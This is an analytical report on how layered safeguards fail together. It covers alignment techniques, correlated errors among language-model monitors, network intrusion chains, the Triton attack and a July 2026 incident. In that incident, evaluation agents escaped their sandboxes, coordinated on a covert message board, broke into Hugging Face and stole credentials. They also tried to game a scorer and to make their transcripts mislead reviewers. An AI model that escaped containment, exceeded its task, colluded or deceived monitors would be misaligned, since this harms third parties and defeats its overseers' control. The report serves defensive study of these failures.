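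There are no failure records comparable to those for pumps for techniques meant to make AI systems safe in themselves. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai therefore relied on argument. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged for each pair whether the condition creates a non-negligible chance that the technique fails.

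The conditions are these:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs, often in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against their overseers.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally.
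- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns in safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the model's answers | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
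| AI feedback: another model rates them | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate: two models argue before a human judge | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering: developers alter a model's internal representations | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
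| Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains on the results | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

"Fails" here means only that the technique might fail. For example, training on human feedback holds up against collusion because it involves no second AI system to collude with, but training on another model's ratings counts as failing because the two models might cooperate.

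The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way developers already train models, but their failures overlap almost completely. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows. A developer who used all three techniques would still have no protection against five of the seven conditions, and under the stricter count described earlier, the three would form a single layer. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both.

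Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the cheap techniques carries high risk. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the rest, even if another that fails under the same conditions is more dependable. They did not analyze monitoring and other outside controls, but consider them promising additions because these controls work so differently.

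The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and its table doesn't show how often techniques fail together. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to capability jumps might fail together in nearly every jump or in very few. The individual judgements are also open to dispute, and the text sometimes contradicts the table. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The table is most useful for deciding which pairs of techniques to measure first.

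### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers often build filters and monitors from language models, so these safeguards may fail together if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. This suggests that models may become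 less effective as checks on one another as they improve.

A filter usually either passes or blocks an item, so the more relevant question is whether models err on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each model erred on roughly a third of the pairs. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to err together on about 0.04 pairs out of the 1,000, but they did so on 51.

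Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. It cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many similar models are added to the panel. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

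In forecasting, too, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) suggests that models from different sources might fail alike because they can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

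These results count against panels that vote more than against layered safeguards. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, whereas a series of safeguards stops an attack if any one layer recognises it. The drawback is that a single false alarm also blocks a harmless request.

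### A measured stack of safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven actual safeguards, mainly around a small, older language model. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, provided almost all the protection. It reduced the success rate of their main automated attack from 74% to 3%, though a different attack succeeded 19% of the time.

With that safeguard removed and the other six in place, the attack succeeded 57% of the time. Multiplying its success rates against each of the six gives only 14%, partly because this counts the underlying model's own resistance six times. Alotaibi and Ahmed got a fairer estimate, 47%, by counting the harmful requests on which all six had failed in separate tests. Chance probably explains some of the remaining gap, since an attack that succeeds in one run may fail in the next. By their figures, each run against the model with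 no safeguards succeeds on 74% of requests, but two runs would both succeed on only about 67%.

No two safeguards were detectably more similar in which requests got through than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, so the overlap did not show that the safeguards shared a flaw. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards. On a second model, which refused more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34%.

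The seven safeguards produced more false alarms together than their separate tests implied. When each was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused in at least one test. With all seven running together, 83 were refused, including 23 of the 40 that had passed every separate test.

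## What do network intrusions show?

Intruders have long used one breach of a computer network to make the next, and investigators have recorded how. These records are the best evidence outside a laboratory of causal dependence between breaches.

### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and applied it to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They divided an intrusion into seven stages, each of which supplies something the next one needs.

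| Stage | What the intruder does | What it yields for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target, for example on conference websites and mailing lists | Names, addresses and a believable pretext |
| Weaponisation | Hides attack code and a backdoor in an ordinary-looking file | A file that attacks whoever opens it |
| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB stick | The file's presence on a machine inside the network |
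| Exploitation | Uses a software flaw, or the user's trust, to run the hidden code | The ability to run programs on that machine |
| Installation | Installs the backdoor | Access that lasts after the file is closed |
| Command and control | Has the backdoor contact a server outside | Live control of the machine |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | The intruder's goal, or a base for another intrusion |

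The paper describes an attempted intrusion in March 2009. Five people received an email about an aerospace conference that appeared to come from someone who worked for the organisers. The intruder had taken a genuine form from the organisers' website and packed it into a file with a backdoor. Opening the file would have exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. Lockheed blocked the attack, so the intruder never reached the seventh stage.

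Within one attempt, each stage depends completely on the one before. For example, an intruder can't install a backdoor on a machine where they can't run code. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain", which they considered an advantage for defenders. This is true of a single route, but an intruder whose malicious email attachment is blocked may buy an employee's password and log in without it.

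The stages are also not themselves layers, because intruders do much of the first two on their own machines, where a defender can do little to stop them.

### The complaint about the outer boundary

Six of the seven stages describe getting in and establishing control of one machine. Giora Engel, co-founder of the security company LightCyber, argued in 2014 that the model encouraged defenders to concentrate on the network's boundary and on malicious software. Lateral movement, which means using access to one machine or account to reach others in the same network, appears only as one possible action in stage seven. For that stage, the paper lists audit logs, limits on service quality and decoy machines as safeguards, but nothing that would block the intruder from reaching a second computer.

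The emphasis on malicious software has also become outdated. Google Cloud reports that BEACON, for years the malicious program Mandiant found most often, appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. Intruders increasingly use the same remote-control software as companies' administrators. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred organisations, found that the use of such tools in its largest category of intrusions had grown by 240% in a year.

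Hutchins and colleagues concentrated on the early stages because a defender who looks only at what happens after a break-in learns little about how to prevent the next one. They therefore wanted analysts to also study blocked attacks and work out what each would have done if it had succeeded.

Defenders of the model can also point out that it helped against an intruder who was already inside. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes how Lockheed found an intruder using legitimate credentials in its network in 2011. Staff at first took the intruder for a new colleague, and the company's director of cybersecurity said "we almost missed it". A few months earlier, other intruders had breached RSA, which made the SecurID login tokens that Lockheed used. RSA confirmed in June 2011 that information stolen from it had played a part in the attack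 on Lockheed.

This is Lockheed's own account of its method succeeding. Even if it is accurate, it also partly supports the critics. A breach at one company had yielded what an intruder needed to log in at another, and most of the seven stages offered no chance to stop someone with a working login.

### A catalogue without an order

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods grouped by the attacker's immediate aim. Credential access means stealing passwords, tokens or keys. Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions on a system than one was given. Lateral movement is listed as a separate aim. An attack can fit the catalogue without pursuing these aims in a fixed order.

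ATT&CK allows for loops, which a chain does not. An intruder might steal a password on one machine, use it to log in to a second, find an administrator's key there, and return to the first machine with full control. Each round gives the intruder more access. ATT&CK is only a vocabulary, so it can't show how often one technique leads to another, but it lets investigators count techniques in the same way.

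In 30.6% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders used what ATT&CK calls remote services, the ordinary functions for logging in to another computer. This usually requires a valid account, so these intruders were probably using both a position inside the network and a credential.

Two of the intrusions that Google Cloud describes show how such gains build up. In one, a group linked to China put a backdoor on network appliances that could not run standard monitoring software. It probably captured valid credentials there, which it used to log in to the system that managed the company's virtual machines (computers simulated in software). It then copied whole machines, including some that stored passwords or controlled logins for the entire network, and took credentials from the copies while they were switched off. The monitoring on the original machines raised no alarm because the group had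 not touched them.

In the other case, intruders broke into a software supplier and stole the tokens that gave it access to its customers' systems. They used the tokens to download customers' source code, which they searched for more credentials. A customer with excellent outer defenses could still have lost its code, because its systems treated the intruders as the supplier.

AI may strengthen an attacker at several of these steps at once. Verizon analysed 793 users whom Anthropic had penalised for malicious activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user had sought help with about 15 ATT&CK techniques, and a few had sought help with 40 or 50. Most of the techniques were already well known. Still, if some attackers get help with everything and others get none, the gap between able and weak attackers widens, which increases the effect of attacker selection.

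### What the 2026 reports count

Verizon's figures cover more than 22,000 data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, so a single breach may involve getting past several layers of defence. Mandiant, a security vendor, draws its figures only from its own 2025 investigations, mostly for organisations that had called it in.

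| Measure | Figure | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials as the first step | 13% | Verizon's contributors |
| Stolen credentials at any point | 39% | Verizon's contributors |
| Stolen credentials as the first step | 9% | Mandiant's investigations |
| Median time to detection, all intrusions | 14 days | Mandiant's investigations |
| Median time to detection, espionage | 122 days | Mandiant's investigations |
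| Median time to detection, ransomware | 9 days | Mandiant's investigations |

Verizon reports that 39% of data breaches involved stolen credentials, but only 13% began with them. In about two-thirds of the breaches involving stolen credentials, then, the intruder got in some other way and used the credentials later. We would expect this pattern if the first breach helped the intruder get the credentials, but it doesn't prove that, because the intruder may have bought them beforehand. The 13% would have been 16% if Verizon hadn't started counting some cases this year as "pretexting", in which the attacker talks a victim into helping.

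Privilege escalation seldom requires a new technical flaw either. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports, based on Verizon's data, that 83% of incidents with privilege escalation involved no exploited vulnerability. It attributes this to stolen credentials, excessive permissions and badly configured systems. The centre publishes guides to secure configuration, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the figure fits the cases above. Many inner layers seem to fail because the intruder can use them as an authorised person would.

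This kind of gain has a price on the criminal market. According to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), access to an ordinary account on a network sells for about $700 and access to an administrator's account for about $1,300. Buyers of administrator access don't have to escalate privileges themselves, which is apparently worth about $600 to them.

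Verizon also found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a credential leak or an infection with password-stealing software in the year before their attack, and that half of those victims had suffered one within 95 days of the attack. SpyCloud, which sells monitoring for stolen credentials, treats such leaks as an early warning of ransomware. But small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year. If leaks came at random at that rate, an organisation would have a more than 80% chance of at least one leak in any 95-day period, whether or not anyone attacked it. The 73% figure can't show that the leaks helped the attackers without the same figure for organisations that escaped ransomware.

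Mandiant's median time to detection rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Google Cloud attributes the rise largely to the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, both of which tend to stay hidden for months. A change in the mix of cases can therefore move the median even if defenders catch each kind of intruder as quickly as before. The median also excludes intrusions that nobody has detected yet.

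The time from a first foothold to a second machine is much shorter. Mandiant's widely quoted figure of 22 seconds is for the hand-off of access from one criminal group to another, not for this step. The security company CrowdStrike is the usual source for the time to reach a second machine, which it calls "breakout time". Its 2026 threat report puts the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. This figure, too, comes from a vendor's own cases, and it covers only intruders who reached a second machine. The two companies have different customers, so their averages can't be combined into a single timeline. But even if both averages are off by a factor of ten, intruders usually have far more time than they need to use a stolen password before anyone changes it.

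### Triton

A petrochemical plant has one set of computers that runs the process and another, the safety controllers, that shuts the plant down if a pressure or temperature gets out of bounds. Engineers keep the two sets separate so that the safety controllers still work if the first set fails. In 2017, intruders at a plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers and tried to reprogram them. Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, investigated, and FireEye named the malicious software Triton.

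The intruders began in the company's office network. FireEye reported in 2019 that they showed little interest in the documents there. They used most of their tools to map the network, steal credentials and move between machines. Accounts differ on how long they stayed. FireEye wrote that they had been in the company's networks for almost a year before they got near the safety controllers, while *MIT Technology Review* traced their presence in the office network back to 2014. Either way, the first breach gave them credentials and plenty of time.

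The intruders got through the firewall between the offices and the plant, probably because it was badly configured, according to *MIT Technology Review*. This let them reach the computers that ran the process, where they also gained a foothold. FireEye found no sign that they had used it to interfere with production.

The intruders then moved to the engineering workstation, the computer from which staff programmed the safety controllers. The controllers accepted instructions from this machine as part of normal work, so the intruders no longer needed to find a route to them. The intruders also learned the controllers' make, model and software version from the workstation, which allowed them to prepare away from the plant. *MIT Technology Review* reported that they had probably bought an identical controller to practise on. Their software used the manufacturer's unpublished protocol and exploited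 a previously unknown flaw to gain greater permissions on the controller.

The last remaining safeguard was a physical key on each controller, which determined whether the controller would accept new programming. Stolen credentials could not bypass it, but staff had left the keys in the programming position. No earlier breach had caused this lapse, and any intruder who got that far could have exploited it. If the keys had been turned the other way, everything the intruders had collected would probably not have been enough to reprogram the controllers.

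A safeguard inside the controllers stopped the attack. Each controller ran the same program on redundant processors and checked that they agreed. In August 2017 this check failed, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. FireEye judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. An earlier shutdown that June had not led anyone to the intruders. In 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

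If tested alone from the internet, the safety controllers would have had a failure rate close to zero, but the intruders reached them from a machine the controllers were built to obey. Safety engineers commonly estimate how often a plant's process controls and safety system will both fail by multiplying their failure rates. That may be reasonable for a fault such as a stuck valve, but not for intruders like these.

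### Why incident reports can't give the failure rate

Triton is famous because the intruders got so far. Case studies rarely cover intruders who entered an office network, found no way into the plant and gave up. The statistics are also skewed towards successful intrusions, though less severely. Verizon counts a data breach only once somebody has confirmed a loss of data, and organisations seldom hire Mandiant over an intrusion that made little progress.

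Two invented networks each have an outer and an inner layer. In the first, 1,000 intruders breach the outer layer and 100 of them also breach the inner one. In the second, 125 breach the outer layer and 100 of them also breach the inner one. The inner layer's conditional failure rate is therefore 10% in the first network and 80% in the second. If investigators record only the intrusions that got past both layers, they will have 100 reports from each network, all describing one breach followed by another.

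Verizon's 39% has the same limitation. It is the share of successful intruders who used stolen credentials, but a defender wants to know how often intruders with stolen credentials succeed. The missing number is the share of unsuccessful intruders who had them. If that were also 39%, credentials would make no difference to the odds of success. If it were 5%, the odds would be about 12 times higher with credentials than without. Verizon's remaining 9,000 or so incidents can't supply this number because they aren't a record of failed break-ins. Many are lost laptops or attacks that knock a service offline.

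The selection also changes from year to year. Verizon says that its contributors change, and that this year it collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware group activity. This skews the sample further towards attacks that ended in a demand for money. Verizon also warns that ransomware groups repost old victims and invent new ones.

The case reports establish that breaching one layer of a network commonly helps an intruder past the next. Investigators can often trace a particular password from the machine where an intruder found it to the machine it unlocked, and differences in skill between attackers can't explain that link. The reports don't establish how much a typical breach raises the next layer's failure rate.

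Measuring the conditional failure rate would require a record of every intrusion that gets past the first layer, including those that stop there. The record would need to show which layers the intruder then tried, whether each held, and how long each attempt lasted, since an intruder removed by defenders after ten minutes hasn't tested the next layer as much as one who spent a month on it. Security companies that monitor customers' machines around the clock probably come closest to having such data, because they see intrusions that they cut short. The blocked attacks that Hutchins and colleagues wanted analysts to reconstruct would also help, though a reconstruction shows what an attack was built to do, not whether the next layer would have stopped it.

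Even a complete record would mix causal dependence with attacker selection. Routine operations occasionally roughly approximate assigning attackers' gains at random. If a company changes all its passwords on a fixed date, attackers who stole one the day before lose the use of it almost at once, while those who stole one the day after keep it. Comparing how far the two groups get would give a rough estimate of how much a stolen password helps an attacker, provided the company detected enough intruders in both groups.

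## What happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents left written reasoning and a record of their actions, so investigators could often see what the agents had gained from a breach and where they used it next.

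Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. On August 26, OpenAI released a long technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research. They took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily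 on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### A shared service and a message board

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and, for most tasks, meant to keep the agents from communicating with each other. According to SANS's *SEC536*, the page for a course on attacking AI systems, the July sandboxes' only network path led to Artifactory, an internal service for fetching software packages. Artifactory itself could reach the internet because it had to download the packages. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

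That credential first helped the agents by letting them leave messages for each other in the package service. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note there asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun leaving their own. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and, OpenAI reports, exploited no flaw.

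By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, which they found partly by using information from the board. On June 26, agents used another flaw to gain administrator rights with the shared credential. They created their own accounts, became able to run commands on the service, and posted the results and any credentials they found for other agents to use.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a day after the agents became administrators, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the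 package service and took it down on July 4.

### How long the repair lasted

On July 5, responders looking into the outage found the unauthorised accounts and took the service offline. They built a new copy, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the route that had led to administrator rights. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board, but the leaders handling the response did not know about it or understand what the agents' communication meant.

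The rebuilt service came online early on July 6. The first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. An agent succeeded just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the service started and within a day or so of OpenAI resuming its hacking evaluations. By that afternoon, agents were leaving each other notes again, this time without needing a credential.

The responders had fixed what they had found in the package service, but it had other flaws. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a blog post about Hugging Face's timeline, Willison (2026) notes that a later release of the service listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The service was the sandbox's only opening, and an agent that lost one way through it could look for another.

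The rebuild also could not remove anything the model had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that restarted the board ran on a research model that had been in training while the first board and the internet access existed. Serious unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply over one of the training runs behind this model. OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the habit and made agents more likely to think of using a message board. If so, the earlier breach had left a lasting capability in the model's weights, which changing passwords could not remove. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since the agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board to learn from.

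### From the internet to Hugging Face's source code

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without using the intended flaw. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, most agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version actually checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their calculated answers and received full marks.

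The table shows the main steps, starting with those in May.

| Barrier breached | What the breach yielded | Barrier this weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents, through the shared package service and its shared credential (May) | A message board for pooling discoveries | The block on internet access, which agents first got past on May 26 |
| The package service's permissions (June 26) | Administrator rights, new accounts and the ability to run commands | Limits on reaching other machines in the research network |
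| The block on internet access, after the rebuild (July 8) | Access to public websites | Logins at outside companies whose users had exposed their credentials online |
| An application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company (July 9) | A machine outside OpenAI under the agents' control | Hugging Face's private network, which this machine later joined |
| Hugging Face's user logins, using 14 exposed credentials (July 10) | The ability to upload datasets from existing accounts | The workers, which are programs that process uploaded datasets |
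| The dataset workers (July 11) | Production credentials, then control of 41 workers | The secrets stored in Hugging Face's clusters |
| The stored secrets (July 11) | A VPN credential, a key to the code repositories and a credential for managing clusters | The private network, the repositories and the clusters' permissions |
| The clusters' permissions (July 11–12) | Cluster-wide rights and access to the underlying machines | Further stored secrets and private data |
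| The private network, using the VPN credential (July 12) | A position inside the network | The code repositories, four of which agents downloaded |

A cluster is a group of machines managed as one system, and a VPN is a private connection into a company's network. "Production" means the systems that run the live service, not those used for testing.

The agents moved fastest in the middle of this sequence. At 04:38 on July 11, a worker returned confidential settings to an agent. Less than half an hour later, production credentials were on the message board. That afternoon, an agent ran its first command on a worker. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to noze's outside summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600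 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on July 11. SANS reports that Hugging Face later rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

The code repositories had two safeguards: a visitor had to be inside the private network and have a key. The agents found the repository key in a cluster's stored secrets at 19:32 on July 11 and extracted the VPN credential from stored secrets 46 minutes later. Hugging Face had kept both where an attacker in control of the workers could reach them, although the two safeguards worked in different ways and either might have seemed strong to someone testing it from outside. The agents held the VPN credential for almost 27 hours before using it to join the network, and they were downloading source code within another two hours.

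### What pooling changed

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the attack's height.

Through the board, every other agent could use the 14 user credentials that one agent had found. Other agents also obtained a production credential, which one GPT-5.6 Sol agent took from the board and used to read ten protected rows of a private dataset. An intruder working alone would have had to make each of these breaches itself.

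The agents got information even from failed attempts. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that the others could learn from the results. After one agent tried a risky method and never reported back, the others posted a warning not to repeat it. Agents also arranged for messages to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, and one of these messages revealed part of the command that started the scorer. A limit on attempts per agent would give little protection against a group that shares the results of every attempt.

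The board also attracted the most persistent agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find and use the board. This is attacker selection, because these agents would probably have got further even without help from an earlier breach.

### The gains that reached July 19

Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process ended their runs, since the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, but the credentials were still on the board. The remaining agents joined the private network that evening and copied the source code. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 by revoking credentials, and closed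 off the machine at Modal with that company's help.

OpenAI's package service was still open to attack. Also on July 13, agents stole its signing key, the secret the service uses to mark credentials as genuine. Anyone with the key can make new credentials that the service will accept. OpenAI didn't yet know about the theft, so it didn't replace the key.

Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found the key material and the code for using it in a part of the service that anyone could read without logging in. These agents ran on another internal model, closely related to OpenAI's next release. They created a new administrator credential and gained administrator access without repeating the original breach. OpenAI observes that the agents had no need to leave a malicious program behind, because they could create new credentials at any time.

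The agents used the new access to enter a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, where they obtained administrator rights. They also read 956 secrets from the company's credential store, including some belonging to the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An attacker with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, though OpenAI reports no sign that the agents did.

A monitoring tool had raised an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 that day. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, took full control of a machine beneath the package service at 15:59, and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. That helped both companies recognise they had been investigating the same intrusion. By then, OpenAI's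 responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### Which steps helped the next

The clearest cases in the table of one breach depending on an earlier one come from inside Hugging Face, where the agents took particular secrets from one place and used them in another. They used production credentials from the workers to reach the stored secrets, then used those secrets to get into the private network and the repositories and to gain rights over whole clusters. The agents at OpenAI used the signing key in the same way on July 19.

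Differences in ability do not explain those steps well. The agents of July 19 used a key that someone else had stolen, and the agent that read ten rows used a credential that someone else had stolen. They all passed the later barrier without having shown any skill at the earlier one. This is close to the randomised test described earlier, except that nobody chose at random which agents would receive the stolen key or credential.

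One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a worker and obtained a temporary credential for the machine it ran on. The cluster let the agent read information about that machine but refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents with other credentials got those secrets from Hugging Face's clusters. This suggests that whether the barrier held depended on the kind of credential. But most of the agents that got further ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be more persistent, so some of the difference may be due to the agents.

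The package service was a shared weakness because OpenAI relied on it both to keep agents off the internet and to keep them from affecting one another. Flaws in that one program could defeat both protections. The service also helped one failure lead to another, because agents used the board to share ways of reaching the internet. The May and June breaches are therefore partly a case of causal dependence as well.

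The agents' judgement also had a shared weakness. About 95% of the 700 agents in the attack ran on the same research model, so their decisions about whether to refuse were not independent. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Several other steps relied only on mistakes that anyone could have found. Hugging Face users had left their credentials in a public dataset. Modal's customer had published an application that let strangers run code on it without logging in. Another company's user had leaked a credential that the agents used to store stolen material. Anyone with an internet connection could have exploited these mistakes without any earlier breach. The agents had to escape OpenAI's sandbox first only because they started out cut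 off from the internet.

The user credentials probably helped the agents more than they would have helped a person, so how much a breach helps depends partly on who the attacker is. Agents had trouble opening accounts because Hugging Face sometimes rejected them as bots when their requests came from an OpenAI server. A human attacker could probably have registered normally and uploaded a malicious dataset, and someone testing Hugging Face's workers with a new account might have found the same flaws.

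### The barriers that held

On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct internet connection from an agent that had already escaped its sandbox and taken control of the virtual machine around it. The agent reached the internet only by going through the package service. On the rebuilt service, agents' early attempts to regain administrator rights also failed, and they didn't find another way until July 13.

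Modal says the agents never got past its isolation. They controlled the customer's application but could not use it to reach other customers' machines. The application and Modal's platform were separate layers, and breaching the application did not give the agents a way into the platform.

At Hugging Face, agents altered a private source repository and proposed a change to its code, but nobody merged the change and it never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

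A barrier that held in this incident may still have been weak. For example, agents replaced a trusted piece of evaluation software in the package service with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it, but if one of the target machines had restarted at the right moment, it could have run the software automatically. The agents' internal safeguards also worked occasionally. One agent asked the board whether it might email a private dataset's owner from the stolen Modal machine, another refused on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that refused had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the workers.

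### Would the missing safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI ran the evaluation without several safeguards that protect its public products. The company says these safeguards would have detected the activity or made it much rarer. If so, the incident is better evidence of what happens when layers are missing than of how layers fail together.

One of the missing safeguards was a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says the filter would have flagged the evaluation as unsafe. That is surely right, but it proves little, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack and the filter would also have flagged an agent that stayed within the task. OpenAI had turned the filter off because it can't measure how well a model hacks while blocking the model's attempts.

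OpenAI also left out the instructions and surrounding software that steer its products. In a test created after the incident, adding them made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 attackers to seven. The real number might have been lower, because most agents joined only after others had built the board and made the attack possible. But a single agent found the 14 credentials, so even a few could have done a lot of damage.

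A third safeguard, called auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI ran it on a sample of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The company also says its current system for reading agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This seems plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about hiding from people.

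But OpenAI improved its reasoning monitor after the incident, using what it had learned about these agents. A monitor that does well on the case its developers have just studied may do worse on the next one. OpenAI's results also don't include a false alarm rate, and responders who get too many false alarms may ignore a real one. Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle how well the monitor works, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

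Both tests also used recorded behaviour, so the agents could not respond to the reviewer, and the results roughly measure how often auto-review fails on its own. The agents in the incident had already worked on deceiving an automated reader, because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, but first they had to break out of their containers, the innermost part of the sandbox. Escaping the sandbox therefore helped them mislead any reviewer that relied on the transcript, and auto-review might fail more often against an agent that could do this.

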